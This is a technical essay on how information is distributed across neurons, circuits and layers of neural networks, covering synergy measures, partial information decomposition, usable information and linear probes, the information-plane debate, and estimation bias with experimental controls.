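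### Synergy as a test of emergence

Riedl and Rosas argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They apply this criterion to attention heads, groups of AI agents and people working with AI. AI researchers often call a capability emergent when they can't trace it to any one component. The advantage of Riedl and Rosas's criterion is that it makes claims of emergence falsifiable. They acknowledge that whether a system meets it depends on what one counts as a part and which outcome one chooses.

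They also argue that synergy requires parts that differ, because identical parts can only repeat the same information. The XOR network fits this argument. While both hidden neurons compute OR, all their information is redundant, and synergy appears only when one of them changes.

Measuring synergy directly is hard in large systems, so Riedl and Rosas describe a simpler score for systems that change over time. Let V be some quantity that describes the whole system, such as its average activity, and let X₁ to Xₙ be the states of its parts. The score for a delay of ℓ steps is

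Ψ = I(V now; V after ℓ steps) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V after ℓ steps)

The first term measures how well the whole predicts its own future, and the sum adds up how well each part alone predicts that future. A positive score means the first term is larger than the sum, which indicates synergy.

For example, take two units whose values change at random at every step, except that their XOR stays the same. If V is that XOR, it predicts itself perfectly, which gives 1 bit. Neither unit alone predicts V, so the score is 1. Now add three units that all hold copies of a second, independent bit, which also stays the same, and include that bit in V. V now predicts 2 bits of its own future. The original units still contribute 0 to the sum, but each copy contributes 1, so the score falls to 2 − 3 = −1 even though the synergistic bit is still there. Riedl and Rosas note this weakness, which makes the score better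 at confirming synergy than at ruling it out.

A classifier that handles each image in a single pass has no future state to predict. The nearest equivalent is to take a layer's joint information and subtract the sum of the information in each unit, which gives 0.38 bits for the OR and AND neurons. *Shannon observables* explains why copies affect this kind of comparison so strongly. A bit available separately from three neurons lowers the result by 2, and one available from ten lowers it by 9, but a synergistic bit raises it by only 1, however many neurons are needed to read it. Large layers usually contain a lot of redundancy, so a negative result there gives little indication of whether synergy is present.

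Riedl and Rosas cite evidence that synergy between attention heads is absent from untrained language models and develops during training. They also predict that grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its examples, is a shift from redundancy to synergy.

### More kinds of combination but no more bits

Riedl and Rosas also claim that, when the number of parts is fixed, synergy has "far greater representational capacity" than the other two kinds of information. Their argument is combinatorial. With more than two sources, information can be available from one neuron, from any of several, from a particular pair, from either of two pairs and so on. Each possibility is a separate term in the decomposition, and the number of terms grows extremely fast as sources are added. The formula in *Shannon observables* gives the figures below. The last column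 shows the most information that on-off neurons can carry in total.

| Neurons | Terms in the decomposition | Most information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | 166 | 4 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 5 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 6 |

Adding terms to the decomposition divides the same total information more finely without increasing it. *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020), which Riedl and Rosas cite in support of the claim, proves that the terms add up to the ordinary mutual information between the sources and the target. This total can't exceed the entropy of the layer, which is at most N bits for N on-off neurons.

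Rosas and colleagues define synergy as the most information about the target that one could disclose without revealing anything about any single source. They show that synergy cannot exceed the sources' joint information about the target minus the information that the most informative source carries alone. So for a layer with a given amount of joint information, this limit is lower when its most informative neuron carries more on its own.

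A short argument gives a limit that holds for any definition of synergy. One can split the joint information of N neurons about a target Y into two parts:

I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂,…,Xₙ;Y|X₁)

If no single neuron in a layer of N on-off neurons carries information about the target, the layer carries at most N − 1 bits about it, because the first neuron contributes nothing and each of the others can add at most one bit. A layer reaches this limit if each neuron is independently on or off with equal probability and the target consists of the XORs of neighbouring neurons. If each neuron instead carries a different bit of the target, the layer carries N bits. With ten neurons, ten copies of the same bit carry 1 bit, a purely synergistic code (one in which no neuron is informative alone) carries at most 9, and ten separate bits carry 10.

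The capacity claim is therefore right about synergy and full redundancy but wrong, as a claim about total bits, when the alternative is neurons that each carry something different. The large number of combinations does provide variety. Ten on-off neurons have 1,013 different XORs of two or more neurons, and a later part of the network could compute any of them. But the ten activations determine all 1,013 values, so the values together contain at most 10 bits. This limits how much of a network's gain the circuit view can explain. Training can raise a layer's joint information by making its neurons less alike, as in the XOR network, but it can't raise it above the layer's entropy or the information supplied by the previous layer.

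### Whether synergy has to be fragile

The XOR shows the fragility that Riedl and Rosas attribute to synergy, since losing either input destroys the bit. With more than two sources, however, synergistic information can survive the loss of any one of them. *Shannon observables* points out that information may be available from any two of three sources but from none of them alone.

In a variant of the masked message, M is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and Z is a random number from the same three. Three neurons, each with three possible activations, compute Z, Z + M and Z + 2M, where counting past 2 returns to 0. Each activation alone is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 whatever M is, but any two determine M and so carry all 1.58 bits. The message therefore survives the loss of any one neuron, but this uses spare capacity, since the three neurons could carry 4.75 bits between them. Three plain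 copies of M would use the same capacity and survive the loss of any two neurons.

The usual tests of individual neurons would miss such a code. Each of the three neurons, measured alone, would carry 0 bits about M, and ablating any one of them would leave the message intact.

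## The view that information becomes more usable, not more plentiful

The single-neuron and circuit views are both about finding parts of a network that gain information. On the third view, the input already contains everything needed for a correct answer. An image of a digit, for example, already determines which digit it shows. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) states that "new information is never added" as a signal passes through the layers. On this view, the layers change how hard the information is to extract.

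### What the data processing inequality allows

The data processing inequality rules out any gain in label information from one complete layer to the next. Armano applies it to information about the input as well. With X for the input, T₁ to Tₖ for the hidden layers and Ŷ for the answer, this gives a second chain:

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Tₖ) ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

Suppose the input is one of 640 equally likely images, 64 of each digit. Identifying the image takes 9.32 bits, of which 3.32 identify the digit and 6 identify the image among the 64 of that digit. An ideal classifier discards the 6 bits on the way to the output and keeps the 3.32. Armano therefore describes the network as an "adaptor" that makes the input resemble the target step by step.

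Under these limits, single neurons can still gain information with depth, and the output can still gain it over training. But if a complete layer appears to hold more information about the label than the layer before it, the measurement must reflect something other than the amount of information.

### Information for a limited decoder

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose a measure of information that can increase through computation. One of their examples is an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text has, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A reader with ordinary computing power can learn almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Decryption adds no Shannon information, but it makes the information usable.

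Usable information depends on a stated family of decoders, such as all linear classifiers. A decoder takes a layer's activations and assigns a probability to each possible label. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct label. For the best decoder in the family,

usable information = H(Y) − cross-entropy loss

With ten equally common digits, H(Y) is 3.32 bits. A decoder that always gives the correct digit a probability of ½ has a loss of 1.0 bit, so the usable information is 2.32 bits. A decoder that gives every digit a probability of 1/10 has a loss of 3.32 bits, so the usable information is 0 bits.

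Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, estimate this quantity by training a small network as the decoder and measuring its loss on new examples. They show that the loss has two parts:

cross-entropy loss = H(Y|T) + D

H(Y|T) is the uncertainty about the label that would remain for someone who used the activations perfectly. D measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the best possible ones. Usable information is therefore I(T;Y) − D, which cannot exceed the mutual information because D is never negative. From one layer to the next, I(T;Y) can only stay the same or fall. But D can fall too, and if it falls by more than I(T;Y) does, usable information rises. In the digit example, the loss alone doesn't show whether the missing bit is absent from the layer or present in a form that the decoder cannot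 use.

In the small XOR network, D falls while the mutual information stays constant. A linear decoder multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. The table shows how many bits about the XOR different decoders can extract at each stage.

| Stage | Any decoder, best single neuron | Linear decoder, whole layer | Any decoder, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
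| Inputs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden layer (OR, AND) | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A linear decoder that predicts XOR from the inputs can do no better than assign probability ½ every time, so its loss is one bit. The hidden layer computes OR and AND, and OR minus AND equals XOR, so a linear decoder reading that layer can extract arbitrarily close to the full bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that such a gain does not violate the data processing inequality, because the existing information has only become easier to use.

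### Linear probes in image classifiers

Alain and Bengio used the name "probe" for a linear classifier trained on one layer's activations without changing the network. They probed ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks of layers and had been trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The probes' error was 99% on the raw image, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. If the categories are equally common, a 99% error guarantees only about 0.02 bits of information about the category, while a 31% error guarantees at least 5.98 of the possible 9.97 bits.

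Part of this trend may come from the method. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each feature over the whole image, and the number of features grew from 256 in the first block to 2,048 in the last. Probes often do better with more features. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that each had 1,024 features, so the features themselves must have become easier to use.

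Some of the gain does not require training. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights reduced the probe error from 8% to 2%, mostly at the first ReLU step. After training, the error fell at every layer with one minor exception.

Kleinman and colleagues used a stronger decoder, with three hidden layers, on a task from neuroscience. The network receives the main colour of a checkerboard and the colours of several targets, and must output the direction of the target that matches the checkerboard. The targets change places at random, so the checkerboard's colour alone gives no information about the direction. With two colours, the direction is in effect the XOR of the checkerboard's colour and the arrangement of the targets.

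In the version with ten colours and ten directions, colour and direction each have an entropy of 3.32 bits. After training, usable information about the direction increased with depth, while usable information about the colour fell almost to zero in the last layer. The increase with depth is therefore not limited to linear decoders.

The same researchers also followed usable information over the course of training. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on photographs from ten classes to identify only whether the class number was odd or even. Usable information about that answer rose towards 1 bit in the last hidden layer. Usable information about the class itself also rose, although the task did not require it, then fell around epoch 100 until the decoder could extract nothing beyond odd or even. This fall did not occur with large batches or small training steps. Even where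 it did occur, the network may not have discarded the information, because a rise in D would look the same.

### Probes in current models

In current models, usable information often peaks well before the last layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models. In nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families, probes classified texts most accurately roughly 50% to 70% of the way through the network. For the largest Qwen3 model tested, average accuracy over 24 tasks was 57.6% at the end of the last layer and 61.6% at the best location.

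Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found a similar pattern when they probed seven sizes of Qwen2.5 for whether a short factual statement was true. The false statements differed from true ones in only one detail, such as someone's branch of the military. The error here is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement and a random false one in the wrong order, so guessing gives 0.5. The error was between 0.40 and 0.48 in the first layer. In every model, it was lowest at 64% to 80% of depth and then rose again.

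The later decline does not always occur. *How Much is Left?* (2026) uses probes to predict how much text Qwen3-4B has yet to write. The probes improve through the middle third of the network and then level off. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a mathematics problem is solvable. In most models, these probes peak in the middle-to-late layers, then level off or get slightly worse.

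ResNet-50 probably showed no decline because its probes predicted the same categories that the network had learned to output, whereas the last layers of a language model prepare a prediction of the next word. An experiment by Odonnat and colleagues supports this explanation, although it used a vision transformer. Before the researchers trained the transformer further on the task being tested, its middle layers gave the best results on images unlike those it had learned from. Afterwards, accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers.

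In a transformer, a rise in probe accuracy with depth can also reflect a gain in information at a single word position. Wu and Wei trained probes on each layer, but the probes read only the last position, where attention heads add information from earlier words. Odonnat and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions, which reduces this problem. They also found a clearer case of information becoming more usable without increasing. In eight of the nine language models, probes did best immediately after a normalisation step, which cannot add information because it only rescales the activations at each position.

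Usable information also increases over training in language models. Wu and Wei probed saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, using the same million labelled statements each time. The error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released model. Since the statements didn't change, the improvement came from how the model processed them.

### Whether the probe does the work itself

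A strong enough decoder can do the network's computation itself. In the XOR network, a decoder with two hidden neurons could extract the full bit from the raw inputs, so usable information would no longer increase with depth. Kleinman and colleagues acknowledge that usable information approaches mutual information as the decoder improves, and Xu and colleagues prove that the two are equal when the decoder has no limits. Critics can therefore argue that the increase depends as much on the decoder as on the network.

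The choice of probe can greatly affect accuracy. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers tried to predict the language model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations. A linear probe was right 32% of the time. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each word position, was right 88% of the time. As a check, the researchers trained the attention probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 28%, no better than chance. They concluded that the probe was reading out information rather than doing extra computation.

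This check is weaker than it looks. Even a probe powerful enough to answer the questions by itself would score at chance after training on random labels, because those labels contain no information about the answers. Training the same probe on the network's input would be more informative. If it did equally well there, the probe could answer the questions without the network's processing.

By contrast, a stronger probe made almost no difference in decoding whether statements were true. When Wu and Wei replaced the linear probe with a small network of 256 hidden neurons, the error changed by only 0.001 on average across 13 models. The number of labelled examples mattered much more. To get halfway from chance to the lowest error possible for each model, a linear probe needed about 1,800 labelled statements in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and about 15 in the largest. The amount of usable information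 therefore depends on the number of examples the decoder has learned from as well as on its design.

Defenders of usable information can reply that the network itself determines what counts as usable. Kleinman and colleagues call information usable if later layers can easily extract it. Each of those layers can only take weighted sums and pass them through a fixed function, so the next layer is itself a limited decoder. This is a good reason to use a linear probe on the last hidden layer, because a classifier's output layer is also a linear decoder.

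The reply is less convincing for earlier layers, which have several layers after them to do the decoding. Suppose information counts as usable if the remaining layers could extract it with some choice of weights. The XOR is then fully usable from the start, because two layers of neurons follow the inputs. In a longer network, later layers can extract from layer 4 anything they can extract from layer 5, because they can compute layer 5 first. By this standard, usable information never rises with depth either. It rises only for a decoder of fixed size, so rising probe accuracy is best understood as measuring how much of the computation the network has already done.

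### Where this leaves neurons and circuits

If information becomes more usable rather than more plentiful, circuits produce most of the gain, but the result may appear in single neurons. In the XOR network, two rounds of combining signals put the whole bit into one output neuron. The late rise in category information per unit in VGG-16 fits this pattern.

In intermediate layers, a successful linear probe doesn't show how many neurons carry the information. A probe on 2,048 features may rely on one feature that identifies the category or combine weak evidence from all of them. For example, a linear decoder recovers the full bit only when it reads both the OR and AND neurons.

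That bit is partly synergistic, so synergistic information can be fully usable. In the masked-message example, M XOR Z and Z together also carry a synergistic bit, but a linear decoder can't extract any of it. A circuit can therefore make information more usable without reducing it to single neurons, and a linear probe can miss information that a circuit carries.

The two-colour checkerboard task comes close to the single-neuron result. The smallest network that Kleinman and colleagues trained on it had three neurons in its last hidden layer. After training, their decoder could extract the full bit of information about the direction from those three neurons, and almost nothing about the colour. Neither the checkerboard's colour nor the arrangement of the targets gives any information about the direction on its own, so the earlier layers must have combined them.

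## How the choice of unit and measure changes the answer

Suppose a layer stores two independent fair coin flips, A and B, in two on-off neurons, either as (A, B) or as (A, A XOR B). Both versions contain the same 2 bits of information, because each determines the other. One neuron carries the full bit about B in the first version, but only the pair carries it in the second, as in the masked message. Measuring each neuron separately therefore supports the single-neuron view for the first version and the circuit view for the second.

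The choice of variable affects the answer as much as the coding does. If we measure information about A XOR B instead of B, a neuron in the second layer has the full bit, but no neuron in the first layer does.

An invertible recoding like this one never changes joint information, which is why Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby treated each layer as a single variable. They also argued that interpreting any single neuron is "practically meaningless" because training can end in a vast number of different networks that perform about equally well. That goes too far if the layer's information has to be usable. A linear decoder can read B from the first layer but gets no information about B from the second, so the recoding also changes the answer on the third view.

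### Neurons, attention heads and learned features

Neurons are a less arbitrary choice of unit than some others. An ordinary neuron applies its activation function only to its own total input, so mixing several neurons' inputs before that step would usually change what the network computes.

Mixing activations after that step doesn't change the network's output if the next weights undo it, but it does change single-unit information, even when the mixing is only a rotation. For example, if the coins are written as −1 and 1, the activations A and B can be replaced with (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. Each new activation is 0 half the time, when it gives no information about B, and reveals B the other half. Each unit now carries 0.5 bits about B, whereas before one carried 1 bit and the other 0. A linear decoder can still recover B by subtracting the second activation from the first.

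An attention head outputs a list of numbers, so treating a head as one unit means measuring a group. A head that outputs both A and A XOR B carries the bit about B by itself, but if two heads output one each, neither carries it alone. The individual numbers within a head are arbitrary, because rotating the values the head passes on and reversing the rotation in its output weights leaves the rest of the model unaffected. The head as a whole is less arbitrary, since it has its own pattern of attention to earlier words.

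Learned features are a third kind of unit. Researchers find them by training a second model to describe a layer's activations as a sum of recurring patterns, each spread over many neurons. If each pattern counts as one unit, a single feature may carry information that is otherwise found only in a group of neurons. A defender of the circuit view can reply that such a feature is really a circuit. A fair method also has to choose its features without using the label. Otherwise, the output of a decoder that reads the label from the layer could count as a feature, and a single unit would always carry everything the decoder can extract.

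If one neuron carries A and another carries A XOR B, the weighted sum A + 2(A XOR B) has a different value, from 0 to 3, for each of the four combinations of A and B. The sum therefore carries both bits, although neither neuron alone carries any information about B. Recovering both bits requires telling the four values apart, so the result also depends on how finely one measures an activation.

### Why exact mutual information is uninformative

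In a standard network, the input X completely determines a layer's activations T. The uncertainty H(T|X) is therefore zero, and the information about the input equals the layer's entropy:

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T)

If the inputs vary continuously, the information in an activation is generally infinite. For example, if an activation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, sorting its values into 2 equal bins gives 1 bit, 4 bins give 2 bits and 1,024 bins give 10 bits. The bins can always be made finer, so the number of bits has no limit.

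With a finite set of images, the value is finite but just as unhelpful, because by this measure training adds nothing to neurons or circuits. Wide layers tend to give each image its own activations, even with random weights. If a layer does this for 10,000 images, it carries log₂ 10,000, or 13.29 bits, about the input and all 3.32 bits about the digit. A single neuron with random weights and a smooth activation function will usually give every image a slightly different number too, so it can also carry all 3.32 bits before training.

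Researchers therefore limit how finely they measure. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* lists binning, added noise and several kinds of statistical estimator as ways to get finite values. Each method adds an assumption that is not part of the network.

Binning treats activations in the same interval as equal, but the next layer receives their exact values. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.01 for one class and 0.02 for another. Both values fall into the same bin, so the estimate is 0 bits. If the next neuron multiplies this activation by 25, it gets 0.25 and 0.5, which fall into different bins, and the estimate rises to 1 bit. Information therefore appears to increase with depth, which is impossible for the exact quantity under the data processing inequality. Growing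 weights can produce the same apparent gain during training.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks with noisy hidden activations, which make the mutual information finite. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with earlier work that added noise only during measurement. When the noise is part of the network, it also reaches later layers, and the data processing inequality holds for the measured values. With a small amount of noise (a standard deviation of about 0.01 in a network with S-shaped activations), such networks performed much like ordinary ones and learned closely related representations.

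The result still depends on the scale of the activations relative to the noise. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If the noise stays the same, the neuron's signal-to-noise ratio rises fourfold, which adds nearly 1 bit when the ratio is already high.

Some measures settle the choice of unit in advance. *Improving the Trainability of Deep Neural Networks through Layerwise Batch-Entropy Regularization* defines the flow of information through a layer of n neurons as

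H = (1/2n) Σ log(2πe·σₖ² + 1)

where σₖ is the standard deviation of neuron k's activation over a batch of images. In a 15-layer digit classifier, this quantity rose in the later layers during training. In a 30-layer network that could not learn, it never rose. The formula is useful for detecting layers that respond to every input in the same way, but it is poor evidence for the single-neuron view. It averages over neurons one at a time, so ten copies of a neuron score as highly as ten independent neurons with the same spread. It doesn't involve the label, and it rises whenever the activations get larger.

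### The dispute over the information plane

The choice of measure was at the centre of a dispute that began in 2017. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted each layer's information about the input against its information about the label, and tracked both through training. They called this plot the information plane. Information about the label rose during a short first phase. In a much longer second phase, the layers lost information about the input, which the researchers called compression. They attributed compression to random fluctuations in the weight updates and believed it largely explains why deep networks do not overfit, which means to fit the training examples closely but perform poorly on new ones.

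In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe and colleagues (2018) found that none of three claims holds in general: that training has these two phases, that compression causes networks to do well on new examples, and that random fluctuations cause compression. The original networks used the tanh activation function, which levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow, more activations fall into the outermost bins near those limits, so the binned entropy drops. ReLU has no upper limit, and networks that used it showed no compression. In the journal version (2019), Saxe and colleagues conclude that the original claims "reflect assumptions made to compute a finite mutual information metric".

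Goldfeld and colleagues then explained that the binned estimates had measured clustering, or how close together the activations for images of the same class are. In their noisy networks, information about the input fell as these activations drew closer together. An ordinary network can cluster its images of the digit 4 tightly and still give each one slightly different activations, so that it loses no information in the exact sense.

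Clustering also makes classes easier to tell apart, so a rise in binned label information may be partly a rise in usable information. This favours the third view over the other two.

Later studies disagree on when compression occurs. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that it can come early or late in training, depending on the starting weights. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2018 study that found no compression in ReLU networks trained on digits and a 2023 study that found compression in VGG16.

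*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) is the most careful recent test, and it avoids both binning and added noise. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks with on-off neurons in the measured layers, which made the mutual information finite. In a large majority of their experiments, information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. In one digit classifier, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than 3.32 bits, which suggests that its activations had mostly collapsed into ten patterns, one for each digit.

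Compression is not always an artefact of binning, but it has not consistently predicted performance on new examples. Across groups of networks, the rank correlation between information about the input and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that a layer can lose information by discarding irrelevant detail or by becoming uninformative about the task.

Their results also cast doubt on part of the early rise in information. In the binary networks they plotted during training, information about the input was highest in the first epoch, whereas binned estimates for ordinary networks start low and rise. They suggest that the binned estimates start low because small random weights produce activations close to zero, which fill only a few bins. On-off neurons turn the same small inputs into varied patterns. Crowding activations into a few bins would also lower the estimate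 of label information, so some of the early gain that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured in the deep layers may come from activations spreading across more bins.

### More joint states than samples

Limited data is still a problem with on-off neurons, even though they avoid the problem of infinite information. Each extra neuron doubles the number of possible patterns, so ten neurons have 1,024 patterns and 20 have 1,048,576. Estimating joint information by counting requires enough images to see how often each common pattern occurs.

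Nothnagel and Geiger put the limit for reliable entropy estimates at about ten on-off neurons with 10,000 images and seven with 800. In larger layers, almost every image may produce its own activation pattern, and the estimate levels off at log₂ N for N images. In their test with 1,000 samples of independent coin flips, the estimates fell below the true entropy from about seven or eight coins onwards and levelled off near 9.97 bits, although the true entropy of 20 fair coins is 20 bits. An earlier study had measured layers of 20 on-off neurons with 60,000 images, far too few for a reliable estimate. For eight neurons with 256 possible activations each, a reliable estimate could take about 10³⁵ samples.

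These limits can be less strict if a layer uses only a few of its patterns, but researchers don't know that in advance. The problem disappears if they can run every possible input through the network. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby could do this with their 4,096 inputs, but no one can do it with photographs.

Estimates of label information err in the opposite direction. If every image has its own pattern, each pattern occurs with only one label, so the patterns seem to determine the label perfectly. The table shows the average estimate that counting would give for neurons that switch on and off at random and carry no information, assuming 10,000 images of ten equally common digits.

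| Neurons | Possible patterns | True label information (bits) | Average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Less than 0.001 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0 | 3.07 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0 | 3.31 |

This bias favours the circuit view because the group appears to carry nearly all the information and each neuron almost none, as would happen with synergy. The bias can also hide the effect of training, because the estimate is inflated for an untrained layer that spreads the images over many patterns but accurate for a trained layer that has settled into a few.

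### Rival formulas for redundancy

Even with unlimited data, the split into redundant, unique and synergistic information depends on the formula used to compute it. Suppose a label has four equally common classes: large animals, small animals, large vehicles and small vehicles. One neuron is on for animals and off for vehicles, and another is on for large things and off for small ones. Each neuron carries 1 bit about the label, and together they carry 2 bits, which is enough to identify the class. Intuitively, each neuron contributes 1 unique bit.

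Williams and Beer's original formula instead gives 1 bit of redundancy. For each class, it calculates how much information each neuron provides and counts the smaller amount as redundant, then averages over the classes. Learning that the picture shows an animal raises the probability of "large animal" from ¼ to ½, which provides 1 bit of information. Learning that it shows something large also provides 1 bit. The same holds for every class, so the average is 1 bit. The three equations for the decomposition then leave no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. Critics object that the formula counts this bit as redundant because the amounts are equal, even though one neuron provides information about whether the picture shows an animal and the other about size.

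One popular alternative, called BROJA after its inventors' initials, comes from decision theory. A neuron has no unique information if someone who sees only the other neuron could do at least as well, at every decision that depends on the target, as someone who sees only the first. This definition gives the intuitive answer of two unique bits. In *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables*, Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2021) extended it to continuous activations and proved that rescaling each neuron separately does not change the results. This solves the problem of scale but not the problem of mixing neurons, and the definition covers only two sources.

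A third formula, called shared exclusions, measures what two observers would both know if each saw one neuron. If the picture shows a large animal, both know that it shows an animal or something large. This rules out only small vehicles, so the probability of the correct class rises from ¼ to ⅓, and the redundancy is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits.

For XOR, the same formula gives negative redundancy. Suppose both inputs are 0, so the XOR is 0. Both observers know that at least one input is 0. That leaves three possible cases, and the XOR is 0 in only one of them, so the probability of the correct answer falls from ½ to ⅓. The shared knowledge is misleading, and its value is log₂(2/3), or −0.585 bits. XOR is therefore purely synergistic only if one rules out negative terms. The table compares the three formulas, in bits.

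| Case and formula | Redundant | Unique to each neuron | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four classes, Williams and Beer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four classes, BROJA | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Four classes, shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| XOR, Williams and Beer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR, BROJA | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR, shared exclusions | −0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

In the four-class case, BROJA supports the single-neuron view, while Williams and Beer's formula assigns half the information to the combination, even though the network and data are the same.

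A better formula may not settle the matter. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no decomposition can have all three of the following properties, which ordinary mutual information has:

- No term is ever negative.
- Relabelling the values of a variable without merging any of them changes nothing.
- The terms follow a chain rule, so that what the sources provide about a pair of targets equals what they provide about the first plus what they provide about the second once the first is known.

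The proof uses two independent fair bits, S₁ and S₂, as the sources and (S₁, X) as the target, where X is S₁ XOR S₂. If we start with S₁, the first source provides one unique bit about it. Once S₁ is known, S₂ determines X, which adds a second unique bit. If we start with X, the sources provide one synergistic bit about it, because X is their XOR. Once X is known, either source determines S₁, so the second bit is redundant. The same target therefore gives two unique bits in one order, and one redundant and one synergistic bit in the other. BROJA and the Williams–Beer formula give these same two answers for the four classes, because (S₁, X) is a relabelling of (S₁, S₂).

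A measure can have any two of the three properties, but not all three. Matthias and colleagues think independence from labels is the hardest to give up, because uncertainty shouldn't depend on what the outcomes are called. BROJA doesn't satisfy the chain rule, and the shared exclusions measure can have negative terms.

Another conflict appears with three or more sources, for example when the sources are S₁, S₂ and their XOR, and the target is all three values. Each source carries 1 bit about the target, but together they carry only 2, so without negative terms some of the information must be redundant. Yet any two of the sources are independent and together determine the target, as in the four-class case, where intuitively nothing is redundant. Matthias and colleagues proved that this intuition, non-negative terms and independence from labels cannot all hold.

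The conflict affects almost any study of a whole layer. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 formulas and finds no consensus on which is best. Only three guarantee non-negative terms for more than two sources, and all three give positive redundancy between independent neurons in the four-class case.

In *On the Structure of Information*, Gottwald and Braun (2024) reject the assumption that a source has one fixed amount of unique information. In their account, a source's contribution depends on what the observer already knows. This is a reasonable way to describe neurons, but it means that the order in which we measure them partly determines how much information we attribute to each one.

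For two neurons, joint information minus the sum of the two single-unit values always equals synergy minus redundancy. This difference is 0 bits for the four classes and 1 bit for XOR under all three formulas. O-information also gives a balance between redundancy and synergy, for groups of any size. Such a balance cannot show how much of each is present, but whether it is positive or negative doesn't depend on a contested definition.

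### Controls for a fair comparison

Wibral and colleagues warn that estimates from limited data are almost always biased and that researchers usually need control data to tell a real effect from the bias. The first control for locating the gain from training is an untrained network of the same design, which should be tested with the same images and the same estimator. Effective information, for example, uses random noise as input, so it is not directly comparable with label information measured on photographs. If the method uses bins or added noise, researchers should also rescale both networks' activations to the same range, because larger weights may otherwise look like a gain in information.

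One can measure the bias by assigning the labels to the images at random, estimating the information, and averaging the estimates over many shuffles. The true information is zero when the labels are random, so the average is entirely bias. For ten neurons that switch at random, it would be about 0.77 bits, and subtracting it would remove the false signal. The correction has to be calculated separately for each network and group size, because the bias depends on how many patterns the neurons use. It fails when nearly every image has its own pattern, because the real and shuffled labels then both give close to 3.32 bits.

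Training a second network on shuffled labels tests whether the gain in apparent information comes from learning the task. This network's weights grow and it may memorise its examples, but it cannot learn what a 4 looks like. If its neurons gain as much apparent information about the images as those of the normal network, the gain has little to do with the task.

Group sizes need to match as well. A group of neurons always carries at least as much information as any of its members, so showing that a circuit of 20 neurons carries more than its best neuron proves very little. A fairer test compares the circuit with random groups of 20 from the same layers and with the same 20 neurons before training. Relay information also depends on the number of neurons in the chosen set, so group sizes need to match there too. Searching for the best neuron or circuit also biases the result, because the highest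 score in a large search is partly due to luck. Choosing the neuron or circuit on one set of images and measuring it on another avoids this bias.

Shuffling activations can be more informative than any redundancy formula for choosing between neurons and circuits. The test shuffles each neuron's activations separately among the images of each class. Each neuron keeps its information about the class, but the neurons no longer vary together within a class. In the four-class example, the pair still carries 2 bits after shuffling. In the layer that stores A and A XOR B, the pair's information about B drops from 1 bit to 0. In the small XOR network, whose hidden neurons compute OR and AND, the pair's information drops from 1 bit to 0.55. But if two neurons share the same noise, shuffling makes their noise independent, and the pair may then carry more information than it did in the real network.

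For groups of neurons too large for reliable counting, a decoder tested on new images provides a check. On average, the decoder's estimate cannot exceed the true label information, while counting tends to overestimate it. If the two estimates are close, the true value probably lies between them. If the decoder finds 1 bit and counting gives 3.3, the data cannot show whether the other 2.3 bits come from a synergistic code the decoder missed or from estimation error.

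## Tests in small classifiers: the whole against its parts

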